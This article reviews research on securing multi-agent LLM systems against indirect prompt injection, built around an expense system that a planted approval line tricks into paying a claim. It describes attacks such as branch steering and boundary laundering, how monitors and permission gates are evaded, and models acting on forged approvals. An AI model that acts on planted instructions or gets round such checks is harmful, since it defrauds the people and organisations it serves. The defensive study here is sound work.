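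According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the security company Check Point's detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. That is over 1,000 times the share of web pages with a confirmed injection, but Check Point's figure counts prompts passing through its products, while the other counts pages in an archive.

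The detections are also unconfirmed, and some may be false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would report a rate of 1% even if nobody attacked. The fivefold rise could come from more attacks, new customers, a more sensitive detector or companies testing their own agents. To separate these causes, Check Point would need to apply the same detector to the same customers over time and have people check a sample of the alarms.

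The incident reports are also subject to selection bias. We know a lot about hackerbot-claw because it attacked public projects, whose logs outsiders could read. An attack on a private expense system would leave no public record of this kind.

Security companies also have products to sell. Sharma repeatedly advertises StepSecurity's software while describing the attacks, and says it could have prevented or detected every one. Unit 42 recommends Palo Alto's products in both its reports. This is a reason to discount their general warnings more heavily than their technical findings, which others can often check. Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. Datadog admitted that an attacker's code had run in its workflow, and Unit 42 reported that Amazon's guardrail, which competes with Palo Alto's products, had stopped every attack Unit 42 demonstrated.

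## Trials of permission checks outside the model

At Datadog, ordinary settings kept the damage small whatever the attacker wrote. Permission gates apply the same idea to agents. Their designers assume that planted text will sometimes deceive the model, so they use separate code to control what takes effect.

In the expense system, the payment agent could request payment of any claim. A gate in front of the bank account would check each claim against a register of approvals and pay it only if a manager had entered an approval. The line on the employee's form can deceive all three agents but can't add an approval to the register.

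### Six patterns and what they leave open

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can meet this standard, so each of their six patterns limits what an agent can do.

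| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
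| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside text | Corrupt the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once the model has acted on it | Influence anything produced before the deletion |

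Map-reduce would suit the expense system. The reader agent would return only an amount, a date and a category, so it couldn't pass on a claim that a manager had approved the expense. The employee could still lie about the amount.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications and describe how each pattern would make the agents less useful, but they don't measure the loss. For example, an agent that answers questions from a database could no longer use the first result to decide that it needs a second query. They also recommend asking a person to confirm sensitive actions, but warn that tired people approve unsafe ones.

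### How CaMeL handles a claim

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a working version of the code-then-execute pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which would handle an expense claim like this:

1. **Planning.** A privileged model reads the finance department's instruction and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program might open the form, extract the amount, look for an approval and pay. The model hasn't seen the form.
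2. **Reading.** A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the form and fills in the fields that the program asks for.
3. **Running.** An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result as a variable, and the privileged model doesn't see what is inside.
4. **Tracking.** The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The tags follow the value. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, the quarantined model extracts an address from an untrusted email, and the address is still marked as untrusted when the program uses it.
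5. **Checking.** Before each tool call, a policy written in Python inspects the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call. One policy, for example, allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source.

The first three steps prevent untrusted text from adding a step to the plan, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity. If the form contained an instruction to email the company's accounts to a stranger, the program would store it as text in a variable and not act on it.

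Like TrajGuard, CaMeL would let the $40 claim through because the claim needs no extra step. If the program pays whenever the form shows an approval, the planted line gets the quarantined model to report one, and the interpreter pays. CaMeL can enforce a policy that makes the payment tool accept only an approval record from the register, but somebody has to recognize that the company needs that policy and write it.

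### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025). At those rates, a company using CaMeL would lose about one in twelve of the tasks its agents could otherwise complete.

The loss in completed tasks can be much larger. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies enabled on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 cases the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. CaMeL also blocked at least 17 legitimate tasks for breaking a policy. A better planner would avoid those blocks only if it could find a permitted way to do the same task.

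Much of the lost capability comes from the planner's inability to see the data the agent reads. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) points out that CaMeL and similar designs let no context return from the quarantined model to the privileged one. If a receipt turned out to be in Portuguese, an ordinary agent could call a translation tool, but CaMeL could do so only if its plan already covered receipts in other languages.

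CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the planner's program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of every order in which the steps could happen, then tests the map against rules such as "no payment before an approval". If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as an example and can repair the program before any tool has run, so there is nothing to undo.

Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo fully in this form. Most of the others depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can read a shared file. The team also wrote seven faulty plans for an agent that handles security alerts. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. Because the team chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, the result shows that CaMeLoT covers a different kind of error but doesn't measure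 the two systems' relative reliability.

These checks on the order of actions also help when the unsafe instruction comes from the user. In one test, the user told the agent to skip the approval because time was short. CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan, but the simplified CaMeL allowed it.

### Attacks that follow the plan

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for every pop-up or missing button it can think of. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo.

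The paper reports that the system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts per task. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection, the protected system completed 62 within five attempts and only 31 on the first.

Attackers can exploit these branches without adding a step if the plan already contains one that serves them. In branch steering, the attacker changes what the agent sees so that it takes the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice that the plan told the agent to dismiss. They tried two defences that cross-checked what was on the screen, and attacks got past both.

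In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works. Across 74 attacks, the success rate was 90.5% against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against the one based on CaMeL. Fixing the plan in advance therefore gave almost no protection against attacks that stay within it. The $40 claim is one such attack, since the planted line only supplies a false answer to a question already in the plan.

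Their own system, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch before the agent sees any outside text. The limits specify which sites the agent may contact and, if a description of the site is available, which operations it may perform and with what values. Separate programs then check every web request and MCP call against the limits for the current branch. None of 199 attacks succeeded against the full system, but 174 succeeded when the researchers switched off the protection each attack targeted.

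COBRA kept 97% of the CaMeL-based agent's performance on the honest tasks in that benchmark. But on 361 general computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 140 inside COBRA and 184 as an ordinary, unprotected agent.

In a small test, Zingrillo and colleagues gave COBRA 11 tasks that lacked a necessary value, such as a delivery address. COBRA asked the user for the missing value each time. When the user supplied it, COBRA completed ten of the 11 honest versions. When the user told it to rely on the record already on file, it completed none, because it had no way to establish that the record was trustworthy. A finance department that wants its agents to rely on an approvals register for expense claims has to build a trusted connection to that register first.

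### Secure agents in an insecure system

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that running CaMeL on every agent in a system does not make the system secure.

One trial used a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator treated the planted text as untrusted data, and neither changed its plan. But the orchestrator put the summary, which contained the instruction, into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planner added a step to email the attacker.

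Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. No agent broke its own guarantee, because CaMeL guarantees only that an agent will follow its user's request, and the notification agent's "user" was the orchestrator.

They also prove that the problem affects all hierarchies in which agents call other agents as tools, assuming the agents are flexible enough to read something and then pass it on. If any tool returns untrusted text, some request will make one agent read the text and write an instruction based on it for another. The second agent's plan then depends on untrusted text, which control-flow integrity forbids. A designer could avoid this by making the agents less flexible, but that would remove much of the reason for having them.

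Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and data, which the planner can't read. The data keeps its tags when it is sent. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The orchestrator could then tell the payment agent to pay if the register shows an approval, and attach the reader agent's summary as data.

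The test used a version of AgentDojo in which an orchestrator and two to four specialist agents share the work, with 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
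| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Ordinary CaMeL provided nearly all of the benefit, and every attack that still succeeded used boundary laundering. The 0.2% figure probably understates the risk of laundering, because the attacks came from a benchmark written for single agents, and an attacker who knew about the weakness would target the hand-offs between agents. The benchmark is also of little use for testing newer models, which resisted nearly all of its attacks without any help.

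The drop in task completion was larger than in the original CaMeL results. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in every agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the strongest two. In several failures, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the dates it was given and returned data for nearby dates instead. The parent agent had already fixed its plan, so it continued with the wrong data.

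The guarantee also depends on the interpreter, which can leave a value marked as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined that value. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their current code may therefore fail to enforce the rule their argument relies on. They ran their tests without any security policies. They also studied only hierarchies, so the results don't cover peers that write to each other freely or share a memory.

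### Delivering, authorising and executing

A policy can demand an approval, but the company still has to decide whose approval counts. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, start from a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved, and separate three relations that are easy to confuse:

- **Delivery** is about who can send a message to whom. A reader agent may pass on an approval without having any right to grant one.
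- **Authorisation** is about which groups of signers can approve an action together. Each signer holds a separate credential and may be a person, an agent or a service.
- **Execution** is about who can request the action, and whether the tool checks for a valid approval before carrying it out.

The gate belongs to the third relation and enforces the second. It accepts an approval only if the signatures cover this action and claim, the signatures have not expired, and the signers include every member of some group that is sufficient under the policy.

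Zhu and colleagues define the **authority cut** of an action *x* as the size of the smallest sufficient group:

κ(*x*) = min |*Q*|, taken over all groups *Q* that can authorise *x*.

This is also the smallest number of signers that an attacker must control to get a valid approval for a false claim.

Suppose the company lets any two of the manager, the finance officer and the department head approve an expense. Any pair is a sufficient group, as are all three people together, so the smallest sufficient group has two members and the authority cut is 2. An attacker who controls only the manager's credential can't produce a valid approval, even by signing twice, because the gate counts each signer once. The attacker would need a second person's credential, such as the finance officer's. If one signature were enough, the authority cut would be 1.

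Approval rules with the same cut can differ in how likely such an attack is. If each signer independently has a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control, the chance of a valid false approval is 5% with a single signer. It is about 0.7% under the two-of-three rule and 0.25% under a rule requiring two named people, although both rules have a cut of 2. The two-of-three rule is riskier because the attacker can use any of three pairs of signers.

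The calculation fails if the signers aren't independent. If the manager and the finance officer keep their passwords in the same file, one theft exposes both. Zhu and colleagues also assume that honest signers never sign a false claim without support for it. A manager who approves 40 claims without opening them breaks this assumption, even if no attacker has stolen anything.

### What models requested and what the gate allowed

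Zhu and colleagues tested four models in separate experiments. They wrote each task in two versions with the same visible text, but a claim that was true in one version was false in the other. The models couldn't see which version they had.

One experiment gave each model 240 false claims of approval and recorded both what the model requested and what the tool carried out.

| Model | Requested the action | Tool carried it out |
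|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column were guaranteed, because the gate rejects every invalid approval and the experiment gave the models no way around it. The main finding is the difference in the models' requests. If someone misconfigured the gate, a company using Llama would lose money on about half of such claims, while one using Claude might lose nothing. A test that recorded only completed payments would make the two systems look equally safe.

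After each of the 257 refusals by the permission check, the researchers showed the model the true state of the claim, and the model chose a safe next step every time, such as asking for confirmation. Without that information, some models might have kept trying.

**Authenticated delegation made models more likely to act, whether or not the claim was true.** In an experiment with 24 tasks, a signed delegation raised requests on false claims by 33 to 42 percentage points for Claude and 33 to 38 for Nemotron. Requests on true claims rose by similar amounts. The text was the same in both cases, so the models couldn't have told true claims from false ones. The increases show how much weight the models give to credentials, rather than a failure of judgement. Someone who has stolen a credential benefits from that weight as much as its rightful holder does.

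Cues about the sender's identity had no consistent effect. Adding a verified identity to an unsigned claim did not change how often Claude (0%) and Llama (98.3%) made requests based on false claims. Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to 0%, but it also stopped making requests on true claims, so it had become less willing to act and no better at telling true claims from false ones. Metadata that conferred no authority raised Nemotron's rate on false claims to 83.3%, so the model may have been reacting to the format of the message more than to the sender. Llama still acted on 46.7% of false claims when the credential was out of date or covered something else.

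This is further evidence against a general rule that models defer to trusted-looking senders. It also makes identity labels a poor substitute for a permission check outside the model, because a label that restrains one model may have no effect on another.

The route that a message took mattered little if its wording stayed the same. None of 27 comparisons showed a difference of ten points or more, the researchers' threshold for a large effect. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, the differences were larger and their direction varied. In one setting, changing the route reduced wrongful actions by 33 points for GPT-5.4 and increased them by 7 for Llama. The route and the wording changed together in that experiment, so it can't separate their effects, but the comparison with the fixed-wording results suggests that paraphrasing does more harm than distance.

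In the last experiment, the attacker controlled real signers. Every false claim passed the gate when the attacker had enough signers to reach the authority cut, and none passed when it had fewer. The gate worked correctly in both cases, because it checks who approved a claim and cannot check whether the claim is true.

Only Llama took part in the full version of that experiment, because Claude and Nemotron had failed preliminary checks on their behaviour, some of which excluded models for being cautious. The result therefore confirms how the mechanism works in one cooperative model. In an earlier experiment, Claude requested the action on only 0.8% of true claims under the two-of-three rule, and a gate that stops bad payments can't correct that caution.

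All the tasks were artificial, and an attempt to test the three relations together did not pass its quality checks. This work does not yet show how often such failures would happen in a real finance department.

### When the reviewer is compromised

Many companies would put a reviewing agent between the reading agent and the payment. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when such a reviewer fails. Their pipeline had a supervisor, a researcher that retrieved documents, a validator that approved or rejected actions, and an executor that carried them out on a database of old emails. They ran Gemma 4 31B on 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran the main tests three times.

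In the harshest test, the researchers replaced the validator with a program that forged approvals. Without a permission gate, the executor carried out every unsafe action. The researchers then added a gate with two checks, a signed token tied to the task and a separate policy that decided whether the action was permitted. The validator was still compromised in every trial, but the executor carried out none of the unsafe actions.

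Safin and colleagues then tested each check alone, in a single run, against an attacker who had the signing key. The policy stopped every attack, but the token stopped none because the attacker could sign anything. A token could help against an attacker without the key, but they didn't test that in this experiment.

The first version of the policy copied the test's own answer key, so its perfect score showed only that the code worked as programmed. The second version, a handwritten list of which actions could touch which data, also blocked every unsafe action and agreed with the answer key on all 60 tasks. This is better evidence, but the same researchers wrote the tasks and the list. The perfect agreement also shows that these tasks were easy to sort, since whether an action was safe depended only on what it did and what it touched. A simple list can't distinguish an approved $40 claim from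 an unapproved one.

In a second attack, the researcher retrieved a document that contained a forged approval. The validator treated the document as suspicious, so no unsafe action went through even without the gate. For the same reason, it also blocked 49.1% of legitimate tasks. Safin and colleagues cut this to 7.4% by adding another model call that removed claims of prior approval before the text reached the validator. The validator then approved 4.2% of unsafe tasks, but the gate stopped them all.

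The forged approvals were obvious, so they were easy for that filter to catch. Subtler ones might get past it. The gate doesn't have this weakness because it never reads the document, which is a good reason to rely on the gate for security and use the filter to protect the legitimate work.

### Where a working gate fails

In these trials, no attack got a forbidden action past a gate on a route the gate covered. Rewording the planted text shouldn't change this, because the gate doesn't interpret the text. Automated attackers have got past trained refusals and detectors partly by searching for better wording, but that search helps them much less against a gate. However, most of the attacks in these trials were prepared in advance, and an attacker who adapts would look for routes the gate doesn't cover.

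**Some routes may have no permission check.** COBRA checks web requests and MCP calls, so it can miss an email program that sends messages by another protocol or a desktop program that writes directly to a disk. Coverage can also be too coarse. In one outside benchmark, COBRA had information only about which sites the agent could visit, and all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. When the researchers gave it a description of each site's operations, it blocked all 14. An expense system that checked payments perfectly would still be exposed if an agent could change the bank details in an employee's record through a tool that had no check.

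**The policy may be wrong.** COBRA uses a model to turn the user's request into limits. Zingrillo and colleagues checked 30 cases by hand and found errors in two. One set of limits blocked a permitted operation, and the other allowed a forbidden one. People make such mistakes too, or make choices with the same effect. If the finance department decides that claims under $50 need no approval, the employee can file the form without the planted line.

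The approvers may be compromised, careless or deceived. Requiring more signers means that more of them must fail before a bad claim is approved, but it also slows down honest claims and gives tired approvers more to sign. If the signers are agents that all rely on the reader agent's summary, one planted line might deceive enough of them to get a bad claim approved.

**A permitted action can still cause harm, even when every check works.** A plan to email today's schedule to the boss fixes the recipient, but text planted in the calendar can still change what the email says. In a benchmark of malicious MCP tools, COBRA blocked all 1,210 attacks that changed which tool the agent called or what it sent. In the other 13 attacks, the call was identical to an honest one and the server did something harmful with it, so COBRA could not detect them.

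## Trials of signed messages, traffic monitoring and voting

A permission gate checks a payment only after the employee's false approval has passed through the reader agent and the orchestrator. Developers can also try to protect the messages between agents by having the agents sign them, by filtering them, by monitoring how they flow, or by asking several agents the same question and comparing the answers.

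### Six agents and 14 kinds of injection

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested four defences on a system that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator divided the work among five other agents, which retrieved company filings, ran calculations, analysed records, checked regulatory compliance and produced the output.

There were 14 kinds of attack, with 50 attack texts for each. Three kinds used the user's input, four used tool results, four used messages between agents, and three interfered with how the orchestrator ran the work, for example by making it send a task to the wrong agent. Two security researchers wrote the first texts, variations were generated from templates, and the team revised texts that failed in early rounds. An attempt counted as successful if the target agent acted outside its permitted scope.

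The defences were:

- **Signed messages.** Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a provenance record that lists the sending agent, the task and any earlier contributors. Agents set aside unsigned messages.
- **Filters between agents.** Every message that enters or leaves an agent goes through checks on its structure and length, and a classifier looks for instructions in it.
- **Tools limited by role.** Rules outside the model stop the retrieval agent from running code, for example.
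- **Traffic monitoring.** A monitor compares who writes to whom, how much and in what order with the expected workflow, and flags deviations.

The table gives the attack success rates. The last column is an average of the other four, weighted by the number of kinds in each group.

| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator | All 14 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
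| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Filters between agents | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Traffic monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The weighted average matches the first figure, but for the second it is 3.2%. This is probably a mistake, since it makes the defences look slightly worse than they were. Some of the other rates are also hard to reconcile with the design. Four kinds of attack with 50 texts each make 200 attempts, so a rate of 2.8% would mean 5.6 successes, which is not a whole number. The team may have run more trials than the paper describes.

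A bigger problem is that the team did not adapt its attacks to the defences. It revised its texts to get past the instructions in the agents' prompts, then used the same texts against the signatures, filters and monitor. Paul and Nandy acknowledge this, and cite a review in which adaptive attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) date from 2024, and attacks would probably succeed much less often against current models even without the defences. The paper also reports only the highest of the three models' rates for each kind of attack.

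The filters inspected every message between agents, yet the four attacks that use such messages succeeded 31% of the time both with and without the filters. This is odd because the filters' length limit was meant to stop one of the four, in which an agent floods another with text. The paper doesn't explain the result.

The filters' classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. A typical job in this system involved 15 messages between agents, so if the rate applies to each message independently, about 30% of honest jobs would contain at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy report a small delay (225 milliseconds on a job of 4.8 seconds) but no completion rate for honest work.

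Limiting tools by role stopped every observed attempt to use a forbidden tool. It made no difference to attacks through messages between agents, probably because an agent can do plenty of harm with the tools it is allowed to use, such as our payment agent's tool for making payments.

### What a signature proves

An agent signs a message with a private key that only it should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. This stops an outsider from posing as the orchestrator, but it doesn't show that the message is true.

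In the expense system, the reader agent would sign its summary with its own key, and the orchestrator would sign its request for payment. Both signatures would be genuine, and the payment agent would pay the $40.

This makes the reported 91% fall in successful attacks between agents (from 31% to 2.8%) surprising. In one of the four kinds of attack, a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output. Paul and Nandy argue that signing prevents this because injected instructions can't be used to forge a signature. But a compromised agent still has its key, so its harmful message would be correctly signed. When Safin and colleagues gave their attacker the signing key, the signed token alone stopped no attacks.

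One possible explanation is that the testers inserted hostile messages into the channel without using any agent's key. The 91% would then be a useful measure of how often the system rejects forgeries, but it would provide little information about compromised agents.

Another possible explanation is that the provenance records accounted for the result. An agent might refuse to act on an instruction if its record shows it came from an outside document. A rule like that could stop the $40 claim, because the record would trace the approval back to the employee's form. However, the paper describes no such rule, and it doesn't test the records separately from the signatures.

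Neither explanation fits the numbers easily. Paul and Nandy say that signing stops three of the four kinds of attack. They do not include the fourth, which floods an agent with text and worked 28% of the time. If signing had stopped the other three completely and had no effect on flooding, the average success rate would have been 7%.

A clearer test would compromise one agent, let it keep its signing key, and compare signatures with and without a provenance rule. Until someone runs that test, I would treat signing as protection against impostors and tampering. It also gives investigators a reliable record of which agent sent what.

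### Monitors that watch the traffic

Operators need a way to detect a compromised agent whose messages all carry valid signatures. Ordinary server monitoring won't detect one. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker can fully control an agent while the usual measures of system health look normal.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed monitoring the pattern of messages between agents. After each round of messages, the monitor builds a graph with agents as points and messages as lines between them. It converts the text into numbers and feeds the graph to a neural network, which classifies each agent partly by its neighbours' messages. If the network classifies an agent as probably compromised, the monitor blocks that agent's messages to the others.

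The researchers trained G-Safeguard on groups of eight agents and then used it on larger ones. In a group of 65, about 51% of agents were giving wrong or malicious answers after three rounds if G-Safeguard wasn't used, compared with 12% if it was. But when attackers planted text in tool results and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger share of agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four layouts tested. In a chain, for example, 29% misbehaved with it and 21% without.

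G-Safeguard did worse when Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) retested it in *When Agents Go Rogue* with attacks written to look like ordinary messages. When all the agents worked in rounds, it caught 78% to 82% of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 20% to 26% of honest ones. When agents worked whenever a task reached them, as they do in most real systems, it caught 49% to 55% and wrongly flagged 45% to 50%, which is close to chance. The researchers were promoting a rival monitor, AcMAS, so they had a reason to want G-Safeguard to do badly. But G-Safeguard's dependence on rounds is part of its published design.

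AcMAS detects compromised agents from the model's internal activations instead of the text. It averages the activations from normal runs, then flags any agent whose activations differ too much from that average. It caught 92% to 95% of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of honest ones, whether or not the agents worked in rounds.

Developers can use AcMAS only on models they run themselves, because it requires access to the models' activations. They couldn't use it on GPT or Claude models that they reach through an online service. Xu and colleagues also do not show what would happen if an attacker shifted the activations gradually to stay under the threshold.

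Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, compared several monitors on systems running GPT-5.4. Their own monitor tracks influence between agents through messages, shared memory, tools and the actions that agents carry out. It estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict what another does next, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It raises an alarm when this influence grows and starts to reinforce itself across the group.

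To make the comparison fair, the table sets every monitor to the same false alarm rate, 5%. The figures are for AutoGen.

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Caught within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, a filter on single messages | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| A model that reads the last ten turns | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| A model that reads the whole record afterwards | 71.3% | Too late by design |
| G-Safeguard | 61.6% | 48.2% |
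| CASPIAN | 86.8% | 79.2% |

The filter on single messages did worst, as we would expect if the harm is spread over several messages. The model that read everything did much better, but could report the attack only after it was over.

At a 5% false alarm rate, CASPIAN would raise nearly 60 false alarms for every attack it caught in an office where one job in 1,000 was an attack. An injection detector would have the same problem. CASPIAN was also tested on attacks from existing benchmarks, so the results are weaker evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows what it looks for.

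Paul and Nandy say that their monitor caught 84% of attacks on the orchestrator. This figure is the relative fall in successful attacks, from 28% to 4.5%, so it doesn't measure how many attempts set off an alarm. They also give no false alarm rate. They describe the monitor as an agent that runs alongside the work without delaying it and can read messages but not change them, so something else must have acted on its alarms to stop the attacks, and they don't say what.

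### After the alarm

Five turns is fast for a monitor, but the $40 claim needs only two messages between agents, one from the reader to the orchestrator and one from the orchestrator to the payment agent. An alarm on the fifth turn would come after the finance department had paid.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. By the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker, the attacker has already misled some agents. Cutting its connections to other agents does not correct the false information those agents have accepted or any records they have changed.

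Isolating an agent can leave tasks unfinished if no other agent can do its job. Xu and colleagues tried G-Safeguard on a team of five specialists that answered questions in stages. It reduced attack success from 88% to 15%, but the share of tasks that produced any final answer fell from 96% to 68%. In our expense system, isolating the reader agent would stop all claims, including legitimate ones.

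AcMAS instead tries to repair the agent by pushing its activations back towards normal and having the model write its response again. On the same tasks, attacks succeeded 5% of the time, and 96% of tasks still produced an answer. This repair works on a message that no other agent has used yet, but it can't reverse a payment or unsend an email.

Knowing where an attack started makes it easier to clean up. On one of its benchmarks, CASPIAN identified the starting agent in 86% of cases on AutoGen. It identified the agent that spread the attack to the rest of the group in only 68% to 73% of cases, depending on the framework, so an operator who relied on it would often repair the source and miss the main spreader.

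Messages can instead be checked before agents act on them. *SAIGuard* (2026), which notes that late detection can allow irreversible damage, simulates how an incoming message would affect the group and holds it back if it is risky. The finance department could get some of the same benefit without new software by paying claims in a nightly batch, which would give a slow monitor several hours to flag a problem. It could also require a person to authorise large payments, as *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication* recommends for high-stakes actions.

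### How many bad agents a vote can survive

Voting takes a different approach. Nobody has to identify the compromised agent, because the honest ones can outvote it.

Computer scientists worked out around 1980 how many faulty members a group can survive. They assumed the worst, which is that a faulty member may lie, stay silent or tell different members different things. If the members exchange unsigned messages and have no trusted referee, *n* of them can be sure of reaching agreement only if the number of faulty members, *f*, satisfies

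3*f* < *n*.

**Fewer than one third can be faulty.** A group of seven can therefore survive two bad agents but not three.

The reason is easiest to see when messages can arrive late. Suppose three of the seven agents are bad. An honest agent can't wait for more than four answers, counting its own, because the three bad agents may never reply. Those four could be its own and three false ones, if the other three honest agents are slow. The false answer then wins three to one. If only two agents are bad, an honest agent can wait for five answers. At most two are false, so the honest answer wins at least three to two.

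Signatures help more here than they did against a compromised agent. If agents sign every message and all messages arrive by a known deadline, a bad agent that sends "pay" to one agent and "reject" to another leaves proof of both. An honest majority is then enough, so a group of seven agents could tolerate three bad ones. A trusted orchestrator that collects all the answers also makes the problem easier, but the vote is then only as reliable as the orchestrator.

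All of this assumes that honest members give matching answers, which language models rarely do. Seven honest agents might describe the same taxi receipt in seven ways, and a program that counted identical answers would give each description one vote.

### SecMAS

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, solve this by comparing what the answers mean. In their system, SecMAS, a manager agent gives the same subtask to a group of agents. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. SecMAS measures the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors. This similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

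Suppose there are *m* agents and at most *f* of them are bad. SecMAS scores each answer by adding up its similarity to the

*m* − *f* − 2

answers closest to it, and chooses the answer with the highest score. With ten agents and two bad ones, each answer needs six close neighbours. Two colluding agents can send identical false answers, but each supplies the other with only one neighbour. The other five have to be honest answers, so a false answer can score well only by resembling the truth.

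This method can fail when three of seven agents are bad. If *f* is 3, each answer needs only two neighbours. When the three bad agents send the same text, each has two identical neighbours, so their answer gets the highest possible score even though four agents are honest. SecMAS therefore needs slightly more than a benign majority, with *m* at least 2*f* + 2.

Wang, Chen and Gong also prove limits on how far an attacker can move the result. Let ε be the amount by which an honest answer may fall short of perfect similarity to the correct one, and let σ measure how widely honest answers scatter. Then the chosen answer's similarity to the correct one is greater than

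1 − *C*²ε, where *C* = 1 + 2√((*m* − *f* − 2) / (*m* − 2*f* − 1)),

with a probability greater than 1 − *m* exp(−ε²/2σ²). With three bad agents in seven, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the bound doesn't exist. With two in ten, *C*² is about 10.2. If honest answers are within 0.01 of perfect similarity, the chosen answer has a similarity of at least 0.90.

Even without an attack, the final answers in the paper's tests scored only about 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.78. If answers to subtasks are about as far from perfect, ε is 0.22 and the bound is below −1, the lowest value a cosine can take, so it guarantees nothing. The good results below are better evidence for SecMAS than the theorem is.

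A second bound limits how close the result can get to an answer chosen by the attacker. If *s* is the similarity between the attacker's answer and the correct one, the chosen answer's similarity to the attacker's is less than

*s* + 2*C*√(ε(1 − *s*)) − *C*²ε,

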